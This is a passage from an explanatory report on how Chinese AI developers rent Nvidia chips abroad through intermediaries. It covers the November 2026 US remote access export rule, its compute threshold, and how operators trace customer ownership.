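Aivres is also the planned supplier for a much larger deployment. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, to use 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Aolani would buy about $2.5 billion of hardware from Aivres, and ByteDance would use it for AI research and development, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) reports that leasing capacity abroad was a legal way around the limits on direct sales, and that companies can then run the trained models on Chinese chips at home.

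Aolani said it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. The plan would have made it about 25 times larger, mostly for one customer. At the rate in the worked example, 36,000 chips could perform at most about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a 30-day month, 70 times as many as the example's 512 chips. It isn't clear how many of the 36,000 were running before the rules changed.

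### Datasection and Tencent

Datasection, a Japanese company, moved from marketing services into AI data centers in 2024. Benzinga (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that it owns Blackwell chips in a data center near Osaka and rents out their computing power. The reported user is Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies.

Datasection had announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney and said that "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers" would use them, but did not name the provider. The Financial Times reported that the contracts, which covered a significant portion of the chips, were worth more than $1.2 billion. It also reported, in a passage that Wccftech reproduces, that the customer dealt with Datasection through a third party. The chain therefore had at least one more link than the Jakarta chain, and Datasection's contract may well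 have been with that third party.

People familiar with the deal named Tencent. One had learned of the connection through business dealings, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, which summarizes a Barron's report. When asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

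Datasection very probably knew who the end user was. It had described the user's line of business to investors, and a company would be reckless to commit that much capital without asking who would use the machines. The public record does not confirm the user's name.

Nvidia did not dispute that such rentals happen. A spokesperson said that the export rules are designed to let approved firms build and run clouds outside controlled countries, and that winning those clouds' business serves US interests. If Tencent was the user, the rental appears to have been lawful, and the intermediary would have kept a commercial relationship quiet.

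### The 2024 tenders

Intermediaries also appear at the other end of the price range. In August 2024, Reuters published a review of more than 50 tender documents posted in public Chinese databases over the previous year. It found that at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named AWS as the provider they wanted but went through Chinese intermediaries to get it.

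Shenzhen University paid Yunda Technology 200,000 yuan, then about $28,000, for an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. US companies could not sell these chips to China without a license. The money would have paid for about 12 days on one server with eight H100s at AWS's list price at the time, about $98 an hour.

Remote rental was generally lawful at the time, and Amazon said it complied with the applicable laws. The tenders show what the buyers wanted and, in some cases, whom they paid. They don't show whose name was on the account or whether AWS knew that the end user was a Chinese university. A tender is also weaker evidence than a record of use. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that had planned to buy AWS services, told Reuters it had not bought them.

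The university's legal name should have been on the account under AWS's end-customer account model, but AWS might have had only the intermediary's name under the solution provider model.

### Funnull

Funnull Technology, a company based in the Philippines, is the clearest documented case of a reseller standing between cloud companies and users they would have refused, though its business did not involve AI chips. In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, a Chinese national. The Treasury said Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies around the world and sold them to cybercriminals, who used them to host fraudulent investment websites. American victims had reported losses of more than $200 million.

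A large cloud company's IP address is useful to a scammer because other networks are reluctant to block it. Legitimate businesses use neighboring addresses or may soon use the same one. A scammer who rents through a reseller doesn't have to apply to the cloud company, and when the company does close an account, the reseller can move the scammer's website to another address.

In January 2025, the security firm Silent Push described the practice, which it called infrastructure laundering. It traced more than 1,200 IP addresses that Funnull had rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Amazon replied that it was already suspending the accounts, and that whoever opened them had used fraud to obtain services temporarily and never paid.

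That differs somewhat from the bulk purchases the Treasury describes. If Funnull paid for its addresses, the providers had not identified Funnull's own customers. If it opened accounts by fraud, the providers had a false identity even for their direct customer. Both could be true of different accounts. The sanctions designation did not settle the matter, because it is an administrative decision that the Treasury makes without a trial.

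### Known, unknown and misdescribed users

The table compares what the company renting out the machines knew in each case.

| Case | Reported chain | Did the provider know the user? | Main point in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Nvidia, Aivres, Megaspeed, Alibaba's Apex | Yes, if the reported prepayment is right | Whether chips went to China; who is behind Swiftdata |
| INF Tech | Nvidia, Aivres, Indosat, INF Tech | Yes, before it bought the servers | Little about the user's identity |
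| ByteDance | Nvidia, Aivres, Aolani, ByteDance | Yes | How much of the plan went ahead |
| Tencent | Nvidia, Datasection, a third party, Tencent | Very probably | The user's name, which Datasection has not confirmed |
| 2024 tenders | AWS, Chinese intermediaries, universities and laboratories | Unclear | Whose names were on the accounts |
| Funnull | Cloud companies, Funnull, scammers | Apparently not at first | How Funnull obtained its addresses |

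INF Tech and ByteDance were known and permitted users of the compute they rented, and Tencent probably was too. The operators would have named these users if asked, though perhaps only to someone with the authority to see confidential contracts. None of the three companies needed a false identity, since each could rent legally under its real name.

Megaspeed is harder to classify. It presumably knew that it was renting to Alibaba's subsidiary, and such a rental was not in itself illegal. It is unclear whether Megaspeed was really independent of Chinese owners and whether it told the truth when it bought servers. If it did not, the false information was about the buyer of the chips, and even an accurate list of its cloud customers would not have revealed that.

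False statements about users do occur in hardware sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore charged three men with fraud over about $390 million in transactions, alleging that they misled server suppliers about the final users. Among the rentals, only Funnull's clearly involved users whom the provider would have refused if they had applied under their own names.

Operators of large clusters tend to know their users because of how the clusters are financed. A small company can seldom buy $100 million worth of servers in the hope of finding customers later. It needs a long contract, a deposit or a creditworthy tenant, and its lenders will want to know who is going to pay. Megaspeed, Datasection and Aolani were all newcomers or small firms that grew very quickly, and reporting points to one very large Chinese customer for each. A user who wants a few servers for two weeks leaves no such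 financial trail and can rent from a provider that bought its machines for somebody else.

### Chains that nobody reports

These cases became public through different kinds of evidence. Malaysian import records showed expensive servers arriving at an unknown company. Chinese public bodies posted their tenders online. Datasection made announcements to investors, people inside the industry talked to reporters, and Funnull's victims complained to the authorities.

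Other chains would leave fewer traces. For example, a private company in China could set up a firm in a third country to rent existing servers from a large US cloud provider. No new hardware would cross a border, so the rental would create no import records. The company is private, so it wouldn't publish a tender. The contract may be too small for a provider of that size to mention to investors. If the intermediary pays on time and its staff keep quiet, the rental might never become public, even if it was larger than INF Tech's.

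The sample also omits successful checks, since the press usually doesn't report when an operator asks who the user is and turns the customer away because of the answer. The press is also more likely to cover a Chinese technology giant using Nvidia's best chips than an obscure company training an obscure model. These cases therefore can't show how often operators know their users or how often deception succeeds. They do show that each arrangement is possible and roughly how large it can get.

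### The 2026 review and the scale of offshore rental

US officials began examining the practice in the summer of 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of accessing such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later BIS's enforcement arm started a review, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting.

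The review was to produce one list of countries with black markets that physically move restricted chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use the chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office, since remote access was not illegal at the time. It was also unclear whether BIS, whose powers developed around the movement of goods, could police cloud contracts.

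The same company can appear on both sides of that division. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reported a suspicion that a Bangkok company had helped smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, with Alibaba among several final customers. Alibaba was also the reported customer in Megaspeed's rental business. Officials who learn that a Chinese developer has used Nvidia chips therefore still have to establish where the chips were.

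A list of countries would show where the rentals happen but not how many chips they involve, and no official estimate of the total appears to be public. Nvidia's sales by country are a poor substitute because a customer's billing location may not be where the chips go. Fortune reported in 2025 that about 18% of Nvidia's revenue came from customers who used Singapore as a billing location.

In three reported cases, INF Tech's 2,300 chips, Datasection's 15,000 and ByteDance's planned 36,000 add up to about 53,000 Blackwell chips. That total is too high, because Tencent reportedly rented only part of Datasection's stock and Aolani may not have installed everything it planned for ByteDance. It also excludes Megaspeed, whose $4.6 billion would have bought roughly 106,000 chips at the price Indosat paid, about $43,000 each. Megaspeed bought different models at different prices, and some of its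 chips may never have served Chinese customers, so this estimate suggests only that its stock was larger than the other three combined.

The sums of money are even harder to add up. The $4.6 billion for Megaspeed, $2.5 billion for Aolani and $100 million for Indosat are reported hardware values, which total $7.2 billion. The $1.2 billion at Datasection is the value of rental contracts, and Apex's $4.2 billion is rent paid in advance, some of which may have gone toward the same hardware that Megaspeed imported. Even the hardware values seem to include different things. ByteDance's chips cost about $69,000 each and those in Jakarta about $43,000, perhaps because the larger figure includes networking and other equipment.

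For comparison, Nvidia's data center sales came to about $115 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, according to The New York Times. Hardware worth $7.2 billion, spread over more than one year, is a small share of that. The true total is probably higher by an unknown amount, since Apex's prepayment went to Megaspeed "and other companies" in Southeast Asia that Reuters does not name.

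## Working out which US export rules apply to a rental

Most of the large rentals that journalists documented were lawful because of a January 2009 BIS opinion. BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the rules under which it licenses exports. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

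The opinion is consistent with the regulations, which mainly control goods, software and technology that go abroad. A customer who sends a job to a rented server gets results back, and the server stays where it is. BIS took a similar view of software, saying that a company could host a program on a US server and let people abroad use it, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

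Rentals became a large gap in US export rules after the chip controls of October 2022. A supplier needed a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company or to that company's subsidiary in Jakarta, but it could ship the same chips to an Indonesian telecoms company, which could then rent them to the Chinese company. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a policy statement that BIS issued in May 2025 on restrictions that apply to some AI training. Ordinary commercial rentals remained outside the controls.

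### How the remote access rule reaches a rental

The remote access rule closed much of the gap on November 19, 2026. BIS, which must now interpret the rule, announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

The rule attaches a license requirement to the chip rather than treating its rental as an export. Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for certain data centers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these as data centers that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power "to or for" particular companies, whether the access is direct or indirect. The companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5,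 a list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Iran and North Korea.

An export leaves the United States, and a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. In-country transfers matter most for rentals, because the chip doesn't have to move. If a data center in Osaka installs chips for Japanese customers and later starts renting a significant volume of them to a Chinese company, the data center's owner or operator, "or other party making the transfer", must get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale.

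The rule's test is where the customer is headquartered, so the data center can be in almost any country. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes the rule as restricting sales to data centers in arms-embargoed countries. A data center in Norway with a large Chinese customer is covered, but one in Texas probably isn't, because chips that stay in the United States are neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country, and BIS writes of "overseas" data centers. So a Chinese developer can apparently still rent a large cluster in the United States without a license under section 744.24.

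"Indirect" access is the part of the rule aimed at resellers. In the running example, a reseller and a consultancy stand between the cloud firm and the unnamed AI developer. If that developer is Chinese, it has indirect access, even if the reseller and the consultancy are both British. The words "to or for" may also cover a developer that never logs in. If the consultancy's own engineers train the model and hand over the finished weights, the consultancy has used the computing power for the developer.

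The headquarters test also covers subsidiaries such as Apex, Alibaba's company in Singapore. A minority shareholder in China does not by itself make a customer Chinese, but BIS expects due diligence to cover "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. An operator therefore has to look for ownership links that would not change the result of the test. The test can also give an odd result when the operator has identified the ultimate parent correctly. A developer that moves its head office and parent company from Beijing to Singapore might stop counting as Chinese even though the same engineers are training the same models.

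Under the *de minimis* provisions, foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled US content often fall outside US export rules. The rule bars a company that knows of a prohibited end use from relying on these provisions, so building the chips into a server in Taiwan doesn't take them outside US export rules.

BIS can still approve a rental that requires a license. It will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its treatment of many chip sales. Under BIS policy as of January 2026, an application to ship Blackwell chips to a Chinese company faces a presumption of denial, whether the chips would go to Shanghai or Kuala Lumpur, but an application to rent the same company a large cluster of those chips does not.

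### Counting chips against the threshold

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP), at one data center or across linked ones. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The calculation excludes the extra speed that manufacturers advertise for skipping zeros in the data.

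Nvidia's specifications for the H100 give about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on that basis, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A customer therefore crosses the 12,000,000 threshold with its 758th H100.

A standard Blackwell chip performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has a TPP of 36,000, so it takes 334 of them to cross the threshold of 12,000,000. The version that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 has a TPP of about 40,000. 300 of those come to exactly 12,000,000, so it takes 301 to cross the threshold. Blackwell Ultra, a later model with much faster 4-bit arithmetic, reaches the threshold with about 200 chips.

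The table applies these figures to the running example, two of the documented rentals and single servers, using 36,000 TPP for every Blackwell chip.

| Rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's planned deployment in Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwell | 1.3 billion | 108 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwell | 83 million | 6.9 |
| Running example | 512 Blackwell | 18.4 million | 1.5 |
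| Running example with older chips | 512 H100 | 8.1 million | 0.68 |
| One server | 8 Blackwell | 288,000 | 0.024 |
| One older server | 8 H100 | 127,000 | 0.011 |

The running example exceeds the threshold by about 50%, so if the developer is Chinese and the data center is abroad, somebody in the chain needs a license. With 512 H100s, nobody would need one. BIS's January rule describes the H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory, as having a TPP below 21,000, so 512 H100s would have a combined TPP of less than 10.8 million.

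Forty-one eight-GPU Blackwell servers are below the limit, and 42 exceed it. Those 42 servers draw at most about 0.6 megawatts. BIS's 2025 guidance calls for additional scrutiny at 10 megawatts, which would power about 17 times as many servers. A landlord who questions only tenants that need 10 megawatts or more will miss many rentals that now need a license.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much hardware a customer can use but not for how long. A Chinese developer that rents 41 Blackwell servers for a year could perform up to 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations without anyone needing a license under section 744.24. Renting the running example's 512 chips for one day would require a license, though they could perform only about 10<sup>23</sup> operations in that time, less than a two-hundredth as many.

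A threshold in chip-hours would track training more closely than a limit on hardware, but it would be harder to apply. Nobody can know a customer's total chip-hours at the start of an open-ended contract, whereas an operator can count the servers in a lease before signing it. A hardware limit is therefore probably more workable for a license that companies must obtain in advance.

### One server and stolen weights

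An eight-chip Blackwell server has 2.4% of the TPP that triggers the rule, but it can run many large models. Two such servers would comfortably hold a model with a trillion parameters, so a customer could rent 40 servers, run 20 copies of that model and stay below the threshold.

BIS describes the rule as preventing access to enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The rule covers the hardware needed for a large training run or for serving a model to millions of people, but not the hardware needed to run one copy.

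A thief with stolen model weights may need to run only one copy. Using the model for hacking or studying it takes a server or two for a few weeks. The operator doesn't need a license for a rental that small, so the rule gives it no reason to find out where the customer is headquartered, let alone who the engineers are. If the thief has no connection with China or another listed country, section 744.24 would not apply to a rental of any size.

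Lowering the threshold to one server would do little to identify someone who runs stolen weights. The rule would then cover every Chinese start-up with a small cloud account, but not a thief from outside the listed countries, and a Chinese thief could still hide behind a foreign front company. Catching a thief depends on checking small customers of every nationality, which is closer to what the Commerce Department proposed for US cloud providers in 2024. The remote access rule concerns large customers from particular countries, and it adds almost nothing to the chance of identifying a thief.

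### One customer in several data centers

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 300 standard Blackwell chips from each of three operators in different countries. Each rental comes to 10.8 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they come to 32.4 million, well over twice the threshold.

Whether this needs a license depends on whether the data centers are linked. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if a network lets them pool resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. A digital connection can be enough. A cloud company that runs two buildings as one system would usually have to count them together. Three competitors that don't know who each other's customers are would not seem to be linked, and none of them could work out the combined total.

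The developer might connect the sites itself by running software on all three that splits one training run between them over the internet. BIS would need to say whether a customer's software counts as linking data centers whose operators have no connection with each other. If it does, an operator could exceed the threshold because of a rental it doesn't know about. The "knowledge" requirement would probably protect that operator, in which case the rule would cover the arrangement in principle but rarely restrict it in practice.

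The developer may not need to connect the sites. It can easily divide many small experiments among separate clusters, as well as the work of running models to answer users' questions. Analysts at SemiAnalysis expect that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

A developer that splits an order to stay below the threshold may be breaking the law even if no single rental needs a license, because US export rules forbid transactions made with intent to evade them. Banks face a similar problem, called structuring, when customers split cash deposits to stay below the limit above which banks report them to the US government. Structuring is itself a crime, and banks report patterns that look like it. Proving that a developer split an order to evade the rules would require someone to see all the rentals together, and BIS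 receives no routine reports of rentals below the threshold that would let it do so.

If a reseller buys capacity from three data center operators and sells it to one developer as a package, the reseller knows the total, while each operator knows only its own part. The reseller may also link the data centers itself if it offers them to the developer as a single service.

BIS should also clarify whose use counts toward the total. Its summary refers to access for "an entity" in the singular, while Morrison Foerster refer to compute provided to "companies" and advise operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves these customers. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented five Blackwell servers in one data center, each would have 1.44 million TPP and together they would have 14.4 million. If the threshold applies to each customer, nobody would need a license.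 If it applies to the data center's Chinese customers as a group, the ninth start-up would take the total past the limit, and the operator would have to know where even its small customers are headquartered.

Operators can raise these questions with BIS in public comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster says companies should comment on the threshold and the aggregation method in particular.

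### Recommender systems and existing rentals

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems do not pose the same national security threat. The exception could greatly benefit a company like ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations.

To apply the exception, an operator must know what the chips are used for, which is harder than knowing who rents them. Recommender systems and language models can run on the same hardware, and a bare-metal lessor normally sees only that the servers are busy, so it would have to rely on the customer's description. The 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia were reportedly for AI research and development, which would need a license. If ByteDance told its supplier that a third of them were for recommendations,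 the supplier could do little to check. A customer could also move chips between the two uses after signing.

Data centers that were already renting significant compute to these companies have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license if they want to continue, a deadline AIAIAI.FYI gives as February 17, 2027. Some chips already in transit when the rule took effect have until December 21, 2026 to arrive.

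BIS warns that data centers that miss the February deadline will "face future export restrictions", which threatens their supply of chips but leaves it unclear whether continuing the old service is itself a violation. The threat should push a cloud company to comply if it intends to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, since its business depends on new hardware. A company that has filled its building and doesn't plan to expand may worry less. Morrison Foerster also says that the scope of the 90-day provision and the way it fits with the recommender exception need attention.

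### What each party has to know

Whether a company needs a license under section 744.24 depends on what it knows, or is aware is highly probable, at the time of the transaction. A server maker might sell to a cloud company in January after reasonable inquiries turn up only local customers. If a Chinese customer arrives in June, the cloud company needs a license because of that customer, but the server maker does not. The duty therefore passes to whichever company in the supply chain controls the chips when their use changes.

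BIS requires "robust due diligence" from data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip foundries. An exporter has to ask who the data center's customers will be. The data center has to find out where its customers are headquartered and who owns them, and keep checking as its customers change. BIS's summary of the rule doesn't mention resellers or colocation landlords, so their obligations depend on how the rule's general wording applies to them.

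A reseller of bare-metal capacity has a lease on the servers and decides who uses them. When it signs a Chinese developer for 512 Blackwell chips, it changes the chips' end user, and it could well be the "other party making the transfer". A reseller of ordinary cloud accounts never possesses a chip, so it is less clear that it transfers anything. Either reseller may be the only party that knows who the end user is. The cloud firm could be innocent because it doesn't know, while the reseller could argue that it transferred nothing because it doesn't own the chips.

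Older rules narrow that loophole. General Prohibition Ten of the export regulations forbids anyone to sell, store, use, finance or service an item knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. A reseller or consultancy that arranges a large unlicensed rental for a Chinese developer would struggle to explain why this prohibition does not apply to it.

The cloud firm in the example cannot leave "reseller's unnamed customers" in its file. BIS's 2025 guidance treats it as a red flag when a provider cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, although not knowing a user's name isn't the same as knowing that the user is Chinese. If the cloud firm asks its reseller for this assurance, gets no answer and signs the lease anyway, its own correspondence contains some evidence of a high probability that the user is Chinese. The firm is in a better position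 if the reseller gives a false assurance, unless something else in the firm's records contradicts it.

Recent prosecutions over smuggled chips show what such contradictions can look like. Prosecutors accused ALX Solutions, a California company, of shipping chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. In the complaint, they cited payments from companies that were not listed as receiving any of the goods, and they noted that some customers had no history of using such equipment. A cloud firm could find similar evidence if a small consultancy's invoices were paid from an account in Shenzhen.

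Morrison Foerster advises that no single measure is enough in all cases and that a compliance program missing one may still be adequate. This is sensible, but it gives small operators little idea of when they have done enough.

A colocation landlord is further removed from the rental. BIS puts duties on the "operator" of a data center, which ordinarily describes the landlord, but its summary doesn't explain whether the term means whoever runs the building or whoever runs the servers. Whoever runs the servers fits the rule better, because the landlord neither transfers chips nor gives anyone access to them. If BIS meant whoever runs the building, Equinix and its competitors would have to learn about their tenants' customers. Under either reading, a landlord that actually knows about an unlicensed rental may risk violating General Prohibition Ten.

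### Five countries with a separate license

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. This requirement depends on where the chips are going, so it applies to amounts far below 12,000,000 TPP and to data centers with no Chinese customers.

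The license requirement excludes companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud company that wants one new server for Malaysian hospitals therefore needs a license, while a US cloud company in Malaysia doesn't. The US company would still need a license under section 744.24 if it wanted the chips for a large Chinese customer.

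INF Tech's documented rental was in Indonesia, and those of Megaspeed and ByteDance were wholly or partly in Malaysia. Anyone repeating these rentals with new chips and a local owner would face both requirements. Datasection's chips are in Japan, which is not one of the five countries, so only the customer's headquarters and the size of the rental would matter.

The main advantage of the country requirement for identifying end users is that BIS can ask who will use the chips while it can still stop them from arriving, including chips bound for small data centers. BIS cannot do this for chips that were already in these countries on November 19. It also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements of their own, which may encourage Malaysia and the others to check rentals themselves.

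### Disclosure of remote users in sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used chip licensing to ask about remote users in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Applicants must meet a list of conditions, several of which concern remote users.

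- The applicant must get a description of the Chinese recipient's KYC procedures and give it to BIS. The procedures have to keep out military users, companies on the Entity List and other prohibited parties.
- It must list any intended remote users of IaaS who are in, or have a headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
- If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that it will not pass on model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user unless BIS agrees. Nor may it give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on them.

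The disclosure condition applies to rentals of any size. A Chinese start-up that intends to rent one H200 server must be on the list, although it could rent a server in Japan without anyone telling BIS. The condition on model weights is also unusual because it continues to apply to what the chips produced once the rental is over.

The main weakness is that the applicant may have no direct contact with the users. A US chip seller, for example, has to get their names from the Chinese recipient or another party that knows them. If the recipient sells through resellers, the accuracy of the list depends on what those resellers report. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but a check inside a Chinese data center would need China's cooperation.

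A Chinese cloud company's customers are mostly Chinese, so a complete list could have thousands of names and change every day. BIS expected the new policy to produce 100 more applications a year and a total of 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That can hardly include the time needed to compile a list of a large cloud's customers. The rule sets no schedule for updating the names, though BIS could require updates as a condition of an individual license. The requirement would be more practical for a recipient with a few large tenants.

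### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered regulating remote access more directly. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's rules, to cover foreign persons' remote access to advanced computing when that access presents a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, but it also needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law. BIS issued the November rule without waiting for the bill, citing the 2018 act.

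The bill would still make a difference because it would let BIS regulate access itself, whereas Section 744.24 depends on a chip being exported or transferred. BIS could then write rules for a Chinese company renting chips in Texas, or for small rentals if it thought they were dangerous enough, without having to argue that a sub-lease counts as a transfer. Clearer authority from Congress would also help BIS if a company cited the 2009 opinion to challenge the rule in court.

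The bill would leave BIS to decide whom providers must check and how, and a user hidden behind a front company would be just as hard to find as before.

### Objections to the rule

Industry lawyers have focused on uncertainty and on how BIS treats past deployments. Companies built data centers while BIS's published position was that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's current claims about the legality of those deployments contestable. BIS answers that the new control is a "logical extension" of existing ones, because suppliers already needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. This is reasonable as policy, since a company that can't buy a cluster in Malaysia gets much the same benefit from renting one. It is less convincing as a description of the old law, which BIS had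 twice interpreted the other way.

BIS also issued the rule without asking for comments first. Johnson cites the American Action Forum, a US policy group, as saying that agencies often reserve this kind of rule for emergencies. But Congress exempted export controls from the usual procedure, and months of notice would have given Chinese developers time to sign long contracts. The drawback is that operators have to apply the aggregation rules before anyone has answered their questions about them, and the February deadline is less than a month after comments close.

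Another objection is that the rule will drive customers away from US technology. Nvidia defended foreign rentals before the rule existed, as did Egan and Heim, but their arguments are stronger against a ban than against a license. If BIS approves harmless rentals quickly, the United States could keep the business and learn who the users are. If it rarely approves anything, Chinese developers will have more reason to use Chinese chips or rent under someone else's name. Some business has reportedly been delayed or canceled, but three weeks is too short to judge.

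China's government has long objected to US chip controls in general, saying that they stretch the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry. The headquarters test gives this complaint some force, because INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health, would need the same license for its Jakarta cluster as a company working for the Chinese military. BIS replies that the same computing power can support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and it has exempted recommender systems because it considers them less dangerous.

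The test is crude partly because operators can check where a company is headquartered more easily than what it does with the chips. A rule based on military use would be fairer to INF Tech, but operators would have to know far more about their customers' work than most operators can see.

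## Finding out who owns and controls a customer

A publicly traded company usually discloses its headquarters and main shareholders. For a private company with foreign owners, an operator has to work out both, partly from records about companies it has never dealt with.

### Tracing the owners

The operator should first check that the company exists. It should get the company's entry directly from the official register, because a customer can alter a copy. The entry normally gives the registration number, date of formation, directors and registered address, and shows whether the company is still active. If a company orders $20 million of compute six weeks after it was formed, it should be able to explain where the order came from.

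The operator then lists the shareholders and does the same for every shareholder that is a company. It continues up each branch until it reaches a person, a government or a company with publicly traded shares. Some branches stop early because a trust owns the shares, or because a nominee holds them for someone else. A shareholder list won't usually show who the nominee is acting for, so the operator has to ask the customer for the nominee agreement. It has little way of knowing whether there is a second agreement behind that one.

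An indirect holding can be measured by economic share or by votes. Multiplying the percentages along a chain gives an owner's economic share, so a woman who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the customer has a 24% share of the customer. But she also decides how the holding company votes, so she controls 40% of the customer's votes. An operator that asks only about owners of 25% or more would miss her if it counted only economic share, so it is safer to calculate both.

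Someone who owns no shares can also control a company. A contract may let an outsider appoint the directors, or one customer may supply nearly all of the income. A pledge like the one Apex held over Megaspeed's equipment is a good reason to read the loan agreement, though it doesn't prove control. Operators can also look for directors, phone numbers or email domains that supposedly separate companies share.

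The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chart, and its headquarters can be far from where it is registered. The parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are both registered in the Cayman Islands, but their head offices are in Hangzhou and Shenzhen. To find the headquarters, an operator can check where the senior managers work and which address the company gives to investors and tax authorities. The Legal Entity Identifier database is free to search and often lists the parent that consolidates a company's accounts. But companies report that information themselves, and many small ones aren't in the database.

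Finally, the operator considers whether the business can plausibly need and pay for what it has ordered. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the 512 chips in the running example cost about $1.1 million a month, or $13 million a year. An AI start-up with no revenue but $50 million from known investors can afford this, but a consultancy with annual sales of $2 million can't unless somebody else is paying, in which case the operator needs to know who. This check can expose a front company even when its registration papers are in order.

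### The Treasury's 50% rule

Once an operator has the ownership chart, it needs a rule for when a shareholder's legal status also applies to the company. The best-known one comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions. OFAC keeps a list of blocked persons, and Americans need permission to deal with them. Under its 50% rule, OFAC also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on any list.

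OFAC tests ownership at each link in a chain instead of multiplying the percentages. If a blocked person owns half of a holding company, and the holding company owns half of the customer, both companies are blocked, even though the blocked person's economic share of the customer is only 25%. A blocked person with 49% of a holding company that owns all of the customer has a larger economic share, but the customer isn't blocked.

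The rule depends on ownership alone. A company is not blocked just because a blocked person runs it and owns 10% of it, but an American who signs a contract with that person could still be breaking the law.

### What happened to the Affiliates Rule

BIS used to have a looser standard for the Entity List. Restrictions on a listed company applied to its branches but not to a "legally distinct" foreign subsidiary, unless BIS listed the subsidiary as well. When BIS changed the standard, it wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could create new foreign companies to get around their listing, and that it often had to publish more rules to add affiliates by name.

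The replacement, called the Affiliates Rule, took effect on September 29, 2025. It extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together owned at least 50%. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%, so Company C is restricted under the stricter of the two owners' terms. Company C owns half of Company D, so Company D is restricted too.

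Exporters also had to find out who owned the other parties to a transaction, and they could be liable for a good-faith mistake. If an exporter knew that a listed company held a stake in one of those parties but couldn't determine its size, it had to resolve the question, get a license or find an exception before shipping. BIS treated a significant minority stake held by a listed company, or board members in common with one, as a red flag. It also acknowledged that the government's screening list would no longer name every restricted company, and suggested that commercial databases could help.

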